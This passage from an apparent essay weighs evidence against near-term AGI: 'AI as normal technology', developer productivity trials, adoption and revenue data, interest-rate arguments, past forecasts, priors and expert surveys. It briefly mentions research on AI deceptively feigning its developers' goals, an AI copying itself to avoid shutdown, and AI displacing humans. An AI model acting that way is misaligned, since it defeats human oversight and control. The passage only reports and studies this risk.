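Even if AI speeds up its own development, the case for near AGI still depends on its fifth link, the claim that AI systems will then take over most work. Firms have used language models for several years, and investors have had as long to bet on the results, so a skeptic can compare this prediction with what both are doing now.

### AI as normal technology

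In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument that replacement will be slow. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its economic effects to take decades. They distinguish invention, which produces new methods such as language models; innovation, which turns methods into products; and diffusion, in which people adopt the products and organizations and laws change to make the products worth using. Invention has been fast, but innovation and diffusion have their own speed limits.

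Safety is one limit on the use of complex models, which are harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning in decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly flagging patients whom doctors were already treating.

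Safety also slows learning. AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself, needed only hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows driving in more realistic conditions, which supplies better data. But this took over two decades, because it would have been unsafe to let cars that drove badly practise widely on public roads. Where knowledge is tacit or private, developers may have to repeat the process in each industry, or even in each firm.

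Organizations change slowly too. Electricity took decades to raise factory productivity because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained people.

One weakness of the comparison is that a system that learned a job as a new employee does might fit itself into an existing office, which an electric motor couldn't do in an old factory. The system could also help plan any reorganization. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that many obstacles lie outside the firm. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. Their argument is more convincing when change needs a new law or the agreement of many parties than when one manager can decide to use AI instead of hiring someone.

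None of the four common definitions of AGI requires anyone to use the system, so slow adoption can't delay AGI under those definitions. It can only delay what some forecasters call transformative AGI, a system that does nearly all valuable tasks at or below the cost of human labor and that firms have deployed at scale.

Slow innovation matters more. If developers must spend years learning from a system's mistakes at an insurer before it can do the work there, the system can't yet do nearly all valuable tasks, and AGI is late even by Open Philanthropy's definition. But this argument assumes that machines won't soon learn a job from a few examples. A skeptic who has already used that assumption to argue that current systems lack an ability shouldn't count it again as separate evidence.

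Narayanan and Kapoor add that once machines do a task, its price falls and people move to other tasks, so the set of economically valuable tasks keeps changing. Under a definition like OpenAI's, which is based on economically valuable work, AGI could therefore move further away as AI improves. A fixed list of tasks, such as the 2019 catalogue in *Forecasting AI Progress*, avoids this problem.

### Their replies to critics

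Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay barely mentioned recursive self-improvement. They replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* in September 2025 that AI can't remove external bottlenecks by improving its own design. For example, a cleverer model doesn't make patients in a drug trial recover faster. In a footnote, they conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

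They also answered the argument based on ChatGPT's rapid early growth. The first 100 million users were curious early adopters, and a year later the number had apparently reached only 200 million. Having access to a product is also different from using it seriously. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on a given day. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

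These figures are now old, but in a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the transformation to take decades. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with him and Kapoor about AI's dangers, accepts their account of the labor market. They reported in May 2026 that Thompson had pointed to average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

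Another critic argues in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* that Narayanan seems to expect something very like AGI within a few decades, which would hardly be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor deny being AI skeptics. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep improving quickly, and they wrote that people who adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing had misunderstood it. Their argument has therefore survived benchmark results that contradicted skeptics' claims, but for the same reason no new model could refute it. Evidence about use could, such as a rapid rise in the share of work hours that people hand over to AI.

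### Trials and records from software work

Software should be the easiest place to find such a rise, because models are good at programming and firms can install them quickly. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial for METR. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects on which they had worked for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had reduced it by 20%, but it increased their time by 19%.

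An earlier trial found the opposite. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task, and those with AI finished about 21% faster, though the margin of error was large. METR's developers knew their own code very well, so AI may have had less to contribute.

Neither trial used current tools, so the 19% slowdown is poor evidence about the tools of late 2026. METR reported in February 2026 that a follow-up pointed to a speed-up, but it distrusted the estimate because many developers would no longer accept tasks they might have to do without AI. The gap between what developers believed and what happened in the 2025 trial is also a good reason to be wary of the 1.4- to 2-fold gains in METR's later survey, which are self-reported.

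*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) used company records to follow 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output. The amount of work merged into the company's code roughly doubled. But the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the number of changes exactly doubled, people reviewed about 53% more changes than before, and the number that no person reviewed rose almost sixfold.

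AI-written changes were about 56% larger than others but just as likely to be merged. They took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval but didn't go through more rounds of review, so poor quality probably wasn't the reason for the delay. He and his colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by letting work bypass human reviewers rather than by reviewing faster. A hospital or an aircraft maker can't make that change as quickly as a software firm can, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about safety.

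Data from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' work, suggest that faster coding has drawbacks. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports that among the 22,000 developers in the company's records, individual gains have lasted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change have grown several times faster than those gains.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found increases of up to 180% in coding activity but only 30% in releases, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). If tasks are done one after another and coding takes about 36% of the total time, making coding 2.8 times as fast yields 30% more releases, and even instant coding would yield only 56% more. The extra code may also have little value, or may improve products without leading to more releases. The downloads result is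 some evidence against the idea that users are getting much better software.

### Adoption and revenue

AI use by American firms is low but growing steadily. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, on the same Census Bureau question. If adoption follows an S-curve through those two points, half of firms will use AI about three and a half years after the later reading, and 90% after about nine. Two points are very little data for fitting a curve, and using AI at all is far from having it do most of a firm's work.

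Revenue has grown much faster. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put it near $70 billion, and Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. The two companies' combined revenue is about 0.7% of the $20 trillion that Erdil estimates remote workers earn each year. If it tripled every year, it would match those wages in 2031.

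Both trends can be real, because the Census Bureau counts a firm where one person occasionally uses a chatbot the same as a firm whose agents write most of its code. Use can therefore grow hugely while the number of firms using AI grows modestly. A skeptic who cites the 22% should also explain why customers pay so much more than they did a year ago. She can reply that some are experimenting, or that spending is concentrated in programming, where AI works best. On the other hand, revenue may understate how much labor AI replaces, since firms will only replace workers with AI if it costs less than their wages.

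### The interest-rate argument

If investors expected AGI soon, long-term interest rates should already be high. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), which won a prize in Open Philanthropy's contest. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect what traders collectively know. In a standard model of saving,

r = ρ + θg + δ,

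where r is the real interest rate (after inflation), ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of their consumption, and δ is their yearly risk of death. The constant θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to someone as she gets richer. A person who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and a person who expects to be dead has even less. In both cases, borrowers must offer more to persuade anyone to lend.

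With ρ = 1%, θ = 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If everyone were sure of 30% growth, it would be 31%. If they expected 2% growth and a 10% yearly risk of extinction, it would be 13%.

Few people are sure of either, so a realistic example needs probabilities. In the ordinary future, the interest rate is 3%, so a promise of $1 in 30 years is worth e^(−0.03×30), or about 41 cents, today. If AGI instead arrives in ten years and growth is 30% from then on, growth averages 20.7% over the 30 years and the promise is worth less than a fifth of a cent. If the two futures are equally likely, the promise is worth about 20 cents, which implies a 30-year rate of 5.3%. The rate is also 5.3% if AGI would kill everyone rather than speed up growth, because an extra dollar is nearly worthless after either outcome.

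If the chance of that AGI future is 20%, the rate is only 3.7%, or 0.7 points above normal. Estimates of impatience and θ are too rough for anyone to detect that difference with confidence. Low long-term rates therefore show that investors aren't treating AGI as close to certain, but not whether they give it a 5% or a 20% chance.

Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates for the next 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either AGI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong. The real yield on 30-year US government bonds was about 1.5% when they wrote in January 2023 and about 2.5% in mid-2025. In the example, a rise of one point would correspond to a 26% chance of AGI. But government borrowing and central bank policy also move yields, so the actual rise can't be read as a forecast.

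Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but it also raises the rate at which investors discount those profits. In the simple model with θ = 1, the two effects cancel, so share prices would be no higher relative to current profits if investors expected explosive growth than if they didn't.

### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Prices may not reflect what the best-informed people think. Those who expect AGI soon may control too little money to move the bond market, and they have little incentive to try. A trader who bets on higher rates may lose money for years before others agree with her. If she is right about explosive growth, much of her profit comes when she needs it least, and if she is right about extinction, she must take her profit before it happens. People who fear extinction may still save, because they plan for the futures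 in which they survive.

The formula also assumes that people who trade bonds will share in the growth. Someone who expects AI to take her job should save more, which pushes interest rates down. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a version of this scenario in which income moves from workers to the owners of AI, and each household's share depends on its wealth when AI arrives. In the model, rates still rose substantially before AI arrived. So unequal gains don't necessarily defeat the argument, but the effect on rates depends on who gains and how.

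Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on what the growth makes available. A person who will only be able to buy more of what she already has may see little point in saving, but she may want to save if growth brings something new and valuable, such as a treatment for ageing.

In the first version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If such releases made AGI seem closer, yields should have risen. Their 2025 column reports that long-term yields instead fell and stayed lower for weeks, typically by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 releases by four laboratories from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields again fell,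 mostly around releases that were good news about the pace of AI, judging by a crowdsourced forecast.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) calls the falls a puzzle, since the prospect of either abundance or extinction should push rates up. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* says the usual explanation is that investors lowered their expectations of growth, but doubts that this fully explains the falls. Greater uncertainty could also explain them, because people save more when they are less sure of the future. A fuller version of the formula accounts for this by subtracting ½θ²σ², where σ is the standard deviation of growth. With θ = 2, a rise in σ from 2% to 3% lowers the rate by 0.1 percentage points.

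The falls can't all have been permanent unless something else pushed yields up. The first version covered 17 releases, and 17 falls of a tenth of a point would total 1.7 points, yet long-term real yields rose between 2023 and 2025. The results still weaken the objection that investors ignore AI. They weaken the original argument even more, because if good news about AI lowers yields, low yields aren't a sign that investors expect slow progress.

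### Capability and replacement

Today's low use of AI, like low productivity figures, is weak evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2031. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2031. She thinks adoption as low as today's was 30% likely if AGI will arrive by then and 35% likely if it won't. The Census figures should then lower her estimate only to about 18%.

The same figures are stronger evidence about how soon AI will replace most human work. For AI to do most work by 2031, firms would have to adopt it much faster than they do now, and then reorganize around it within a few years. Suppose she starts with a 20% chance that this will happen. If she thinks today's adoption is five times as likely if it won't happen as if it will, that chance falls to about 5%. The ratio of five is a guess, and fast-growing revenue is a reason to choose a smaller one. She should reconsider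 if software releases began to rise in step with coding activity, or if new firms with few employees began to take large markets from established ones. Such firms would have no old organization to rebuild, so they would avoid most of the company-level delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

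## Past predictions and expert surveys

A skeptic can also judge the case for near AGI without examining any of its five links, by taking what forecasters call the outside view. Forecasters choose a reference class (a set of similar past cases), find out how those cases turned out, and only then adjust for whatever is special about the present one. For example, a homeowner might ask how long her neighbours' kitchen renovations took before she reads her own builder's schedule. The method guards against trusting a story because it sounds plausible, which may be a risk with a chain of five likely-sounding claims.

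### Forecasts that came too early

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do." Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in about 1978, and by 1970 he was making a similar forecast for about 1994.

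Muehlhauser (2016) traced many optimistic quotations about AI to their sources for Open Philanthropy, and found that the optimism was real but that people often exaggerate it. In the same passage as his optimistic forecast, Simon predicted that people would keep their advantage in jobs involving rough physical surroundings or face-to-face contact. An even bolder forecast, that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine. The article attributed the forecast to Minsky, who denied having said it, and also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

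Experts have not always said that AI is twenty years away. In 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed 63 or 67 of his British and American colleagues (accounts differ) about when computers would show adult human intelligence. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. By the usual definitions of AGI, the first two groups were wrong and the third may still be right. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer of 50 years was longer than in almost all later surveys. However, the form seems to have offered no choice between 20 and 50 years. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect.

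The famous failed predictions therefore come mostly from one short period and from people who chose to speak publicly. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the dates predicted in public statements are roughly a decade earlier than those from surveys of similar people.

In the best-known study of past predictions, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. The predictions often differed by fifty years, and about a third put AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They reported that experts' predictions looked the same as those of non-experts, and the same as 15 predictions that had already failed. They rejected a popular joke that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

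Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Ray Kurzweil and four other people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong redid part of the analysis. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions put it 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. AI Impacts cleaned the data and cut it to 65 predictions. In those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AGI researchers may know more, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it.

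The resemblance to failed predictions is also weak evidence. A prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date within 22 years, so predictions of long waits were bound to be rare among the failures. Repeatedly predicting that AGI is twenty years away isn't necessarily a mistake, either. If AGI had a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date would have been twenty years away in 1960, 1990 and 2020.

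Armstrong and Sotala's reason for expecting bad forecasts holds up better. Experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody who forecasts AGI has had that feedback. Sarma and colleagues found the same problem in 2026. Armstrong and Sotala also argued that progress is much easier to predict when it takes hard work than when it takes new insight. Their example of insight was the Riemann Hypothesis, which they thought probably wasn't close to being proved because it had been open for so long. A mathematician proved it with an AI system's help 14 years later. So if AGI needs new ideas, it could arrive earlier or later than forecast.

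More recent failed predictions concern particular jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years. In 2025 there was still no sign that radiologists would soon lose their jobs. Many engineers and executives also expected driverless cars to be common by now. Cruise, once a leading developer, has closed, and Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on autonomous driving, said in October 2025 that the problem was nowhere near solved. He noted that few such cars were on the road and that remote staff helped to run them. Defenders of the technology cite crash data from Waymo, which runs cars without drivers, as evidence that its cars are already safer than human drivers. But Waymo limits where its cars go, so even if they are safer, they can't replace human drivers everywhere.

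These cases resemble AGI more closely than chess does, because the forecasts were about replacing workers. But people remember them because they failed, and a forecast that misses its date may still come true later. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That was wrong for the world as a whole, but by mid-2026 Anthropic said Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's own code.

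### Forecasts that came too late

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high school history essay. Alexander graded their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. The researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and had named the right year for the essay.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with a similar panel, which did much worse. By 2023, nine milestones had been reached before the panel's median date and none had been reached later. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. At least three had already been reached when the panel answered, including beating champions at poker. ChatGPT came out three months later and reached five more, which the panel had placed four to ten years away.

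Alexander suggests that, whatever the year, people predict an event will happen in a number of years that sounds reasonable. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, about half the shift expected if people had repeated the same number of years. This habit causes small errors while progress is slow but large ones when progress speeds up. In 2016 researchers expected a machine to prove a theorem worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and in 2022 they expected it in 2037. After the Riemann proof, both dates look too late, although a person contributed to that proof. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2016 also expected machines to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, and machines still hadn't done so by 2023.

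The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar fault in its own panel of AI experts. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says recent benchmark results suggest that the institute's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This doesn't prove that the panel's date for AGI is too late, since benchmarks mostly cover the work at which AI improves fastest. But a skeptic who quotes the panel's long timeline should also mention this warning.

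In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews argues that people who expected AI to progress quickly have often been right. He works for a funder of AI safety research. People also remember successful forecasts as selectively as failed ones, so neither kind of example shows what share of all forecasts came true.

### From a reference class to a number

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, shows how to turn a reference class into a probability. He imagines someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began, who learns each year only how much effort went into AI and that AGI hasn't arrived. He asks how likely she should think AGI is in the years ahead. Her answer is a prior, a probability set before considering any evidence about how close researchers are.

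Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate of the chance of AGI, based on how many years people have failed to build it. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures, the next trial has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. With 64 failed years by 2020, the rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also gives the first trial a 50% chance, so in 1956 it would have put the chance of AGI by 1966 at an absurdly high 91%.

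Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, 1/N. In his preferred version, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m / (N + n + m − 1).

If the first-year chance of success was 1 in 300 (N = 300), and 70 years have passed without success by the end of 2026, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/379, or about 2.6%. The result depends heavily on N, rising to 5.6% if N is 100 and falling to 0.9% if N is 1,000. Davidson favours values of N in that range after considering how often ambitious research fields reach their goals and how often inventions transform work, but he admits the choice is highly subjective.

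Under this method, seventy years of failure to build AGI lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. A skeptic who gets a tiny probability this way therefore gets it mainly from the initial assumption that AGI would probably take centuries.

The result also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson also counted percentage increases in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the compute used for the largest systems, as trials. The table gives his 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

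| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Counting trials by compute gives a higher chance of AGI than counting them by years, because compute grows so quickly that a few years contain many trials. Suppose that the compute in the largest training runs has doubled 70 times since 1956, that each doubling is one trial, and that the first trial had a 1 in 300 chance of producing AGI. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the next ten years contain 20 doublings, and the chance of AGI is 20/389, or 5.1%, nearly twice the result from counting years. If growth slows to one doubling a year, the chance falls back to 2.6%. A skeptic who expects spending on chips to level off therefore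 has a reason for a lower prior.

Davidson gave each way of counting a weight of 30% and gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. His overall estimate of the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, which explains Davidson's method, calls the method "useless" because research has no clear first trial with a sensible probability. Davidson's answer is that the trials needn't be real, since they are a convenient way to spread probability over the amount of time or compute that AGI might take. This answers the objection, but the forecaster must still choose the spread by intuition.

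The same history can also support reference classes that lead to opposite predictions. Fisher and Severini explain that Kurzweil accepts that each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but he sees progress as a succession of technologies, each rising more steeply than the last. If the class is single technologies, language models should level off soon, but if it is the whole history of computing, another technology should take over when they do. Fisher and Severini also give an example of how extrapolation can go wrong. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams predicted from the growth of coal production that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

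### What the surveys asked

Surveys of people who know the field don't fully avoid these choices, because the main ones asked different questions. Most of the answers are also now old.

Skeptics often cite the survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of its 475 respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

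| Survey | Date of answers | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace's first survey | 2016 | 352 AI researchers | HLMI 2061, full automation 2138 |
| Grace's second survey | 2022 | About 740 AI researchers | HLMI about 2060, full automation 2164 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | HLMI 2047, full automation 2116 |
| AAAI | Before March 2025 | 475, mostly academics | 76% thought scaling current approaches unlikely to yield AGI |
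| Forecasting Research Institute | April and May 2026 | Panel of AI experts | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |

The AAAI question did not specify a date. A respondent could call success by scaling unlikely but expect a new method to produce AGI in 2031, or call it likely but not expect it until 2090. The respondents answered before most of the results of 2025 and 2026, and what counts as a "current approach" has since changed. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrows the finding to language models, although the question covered current approaches generally.

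A skeptic can still use the survey's 76% as evidence that scaling isn't enough, but its effect on a timeline forecast may be modest. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance if scaling is enough and a 15% chance if it isn't. If the survey lowers her confidence that scaling is enough from 50% to 30%, her chance of AGI by 2035 falls from about 38% to 29%.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that different people answered the questions about HLMI and full automation in Grace's 2023 survey. But the survey assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the 69-year gap between the dates. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for HLMI hardly changed, while the date for full automation moved 26 years later. In the 2023 survey, the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. No event in AI research obviously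 explains that pattern, so much of it is probably noise.

Sarma and colleagues report that changing how a survey asks the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. In the 2016 survey, some researchers named the year by which a machine would have a 50% chance of reaching a milestone, and others gave the chance for a fixed year. For one image-recognition task, answers to the first question put the 50% chance at 2020, and answers to the second put it at 2026. Many respondents had probably never thought about when machines would reach these milestones. In 2022, only 17% of the researchers Grace contacted answered.

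The 2026 panel's median date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying this by the 50% chance that a median date implies gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so an unconditional median would be later. This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people. The change from 2047 in 2023 to 2050 in 2026 also doesn't show that experts have grown more cautious, since the people, the definitions and the condition all differ. The panel answered before the September release of GPT-6 Astra.

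### What a skeptic may conclude

Pointing out that earlier predictions of AGI failed is a good reply to someone who offers only authority. If Simon and Minsky could be so wrong, Hassabis's title doesn't make his "two or three years" reliable. But the same reply applies to long forecasts. If experts can't predict AGI, a skeptic has no better reason to trust the expert who says 2050 than the one who says 2030. Bad forecasting is a reason to spread probability over more years, including early ones.

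Disagreement among experts has the same effect. Suppose half of them give AGI by 2035 a 70% chance, half give it 10%, and a skeptic can't tell which group is better informed. The average is 40%. If she answers 10%, she is siding with one group and needs an argument for doing so.

The outside view helps a skeptic most at the start of a forecast. Someone who counts years and starts from a 2.6% chance of AGI within ten years needs very strong evidence before she should expect it. If she thinks the progress of 2025 and 2026 is ten times as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't, her estimate rises to 21%. Someone who starts from 15%, Davidson's central figure for compute, rises to 64% on the same evidence. Past forecasts can't show which reference class is right, and the factor of ten has to come from evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving.

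## How published critiques have been judged against each other

A skeptic who needs evidence to move her from a starting probability can choose from many published arguments. People have already compared some of them by offering prizes, asking opponents to work together, checking the code behind a forecast, and waiting to see what happened.

### A prize for changing minds

In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays on either the probability of AGI by January 1, 2043, or the probability that, if AGI arrives by 2070, humanity will lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe, such as extinction. An anonymous panel of the organization's staff judged the essays, giving 67% of the weight to how much an essay changed their beliefs by raising new considerations and 33% to how well it clarified concepts. When the contest opened, the panelists' estimates of the probability of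 AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%.

Every judge already thought AGI by 2043 was less likely than not. A careful essay that argued for 25% might have been right and still earned little, because many judges would have agreed with it before reading it. An essay could also win by making the judges expect AGI sooner.

Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, names six winners from 135 submissions:

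- First prizes of $50,000 went to Chow and colleagues for the interest-rate argument, and to Quintin Pope, who argued that evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its developers' control.
- Second prizes of $37,500 went to David Wheaton, who put the default chance that an AI would deceptively pretend to share its developers' goals below 1%, and to Zach Freitas-Groff, who used reference classes to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe.
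- Third prizes of $25,000 went to Michael Cohen, who argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and to Alex Bates, who studied how uncertainty about the inputs affects forecasts of AI risk.

Only the interest-rate essay was mainly about when AGI will arrive. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, took a more extreme position on that question and won nothing. It lists ten conditions, from inventing the algorithms to avoiding a major war, estimates the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were met, and multiplies the estimates to get 0.4%. Ten conditions at 58% each give about the same result, and raising each to 80% gives 11%.

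The judges didn't necessarily agree with the winning essays. Schukraft writes that they sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, and that a different panel could reasonably have picked other winners. When a reader asked how much the essays had changed the organization's views, he replied that he wouldn't interpret them as "collectively moving our views a ton." The announcement doesn't include the organization's estimates from before and after the contest. The interest-rate essay won its prize before Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields fell around good news about AI, a finding that weakens the essay's argument.

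The philosopher David Thorstad had objected to the judging before the deadline. In a comment on *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023), he wrote that Open Philanthropy had "quite strong and niche views" about AI, and that deliberation among like-minded people often ends in groupthink. He wanted at most one or two staff members on the panel, scientists and industry professionals in the other seats, and the entrants' names hidden throughout. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink but replied that outside judges could hardly represent the views the contest was trying to change.

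The funder and Thorstad wanted different things from a contest. A funder that wants to know whether it is making a mistake has good reason to ask its own staff what persuaded them. Other people learn only which arguments impressed one group of colleagues, and would have learned more from Thorstad's panel.

### Opponents who worked together

Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its own views on AI. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters (generalists with an excellent record of predictions) and 89 experts forecast various threats to humanity. They deliberated in four stages, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The two groups still disagreed substantially about AI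 at the end.

To find out why, the institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics read, debated and forecast together for eight weeks. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

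The main forecasts were about risk, not about when AGI will arrive. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The two groups moved by similar proportions, with the skeptics' odds rising by a fifth and the worried group's falling by a quarter. But the worried group's final figure was still more than 160 times the skeptics', and many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments.

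Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of this. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, which is roughly what Dennett's first rule and Caplan's test require. However, one reader noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the worried group's main point, that survival requires many things to go right.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help, but they expected the answer to close only 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which dominate public debate, were weak cruxes. Both groups considered changes of mind among their own peers much more informative.

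The groups' timelines were surprisingly close. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. So a person can be very skeptical about disaster and still expect something like AGI this century. The groups may still have disagreed about 2035, and they expected very different things to follow. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the skeptics. Their forecasts of severe harm from AI were much closer over a thousand years, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the skeptics. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the conclusion that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale.

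The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. This distrust counts against the five-link case for near AGI, but also against the ten conditions of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. A commenter on the results suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who expects more of the same. If so, the case for near AGI is long partly because of what it predicts, and its length is not a sign of carelessness.

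Small shifts in belief are common when scientific opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had done so. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. The lack of agreement between the two groups of forecasters is therefore weak evidence that either group was unreasonable.

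### The dispute over AI 2027

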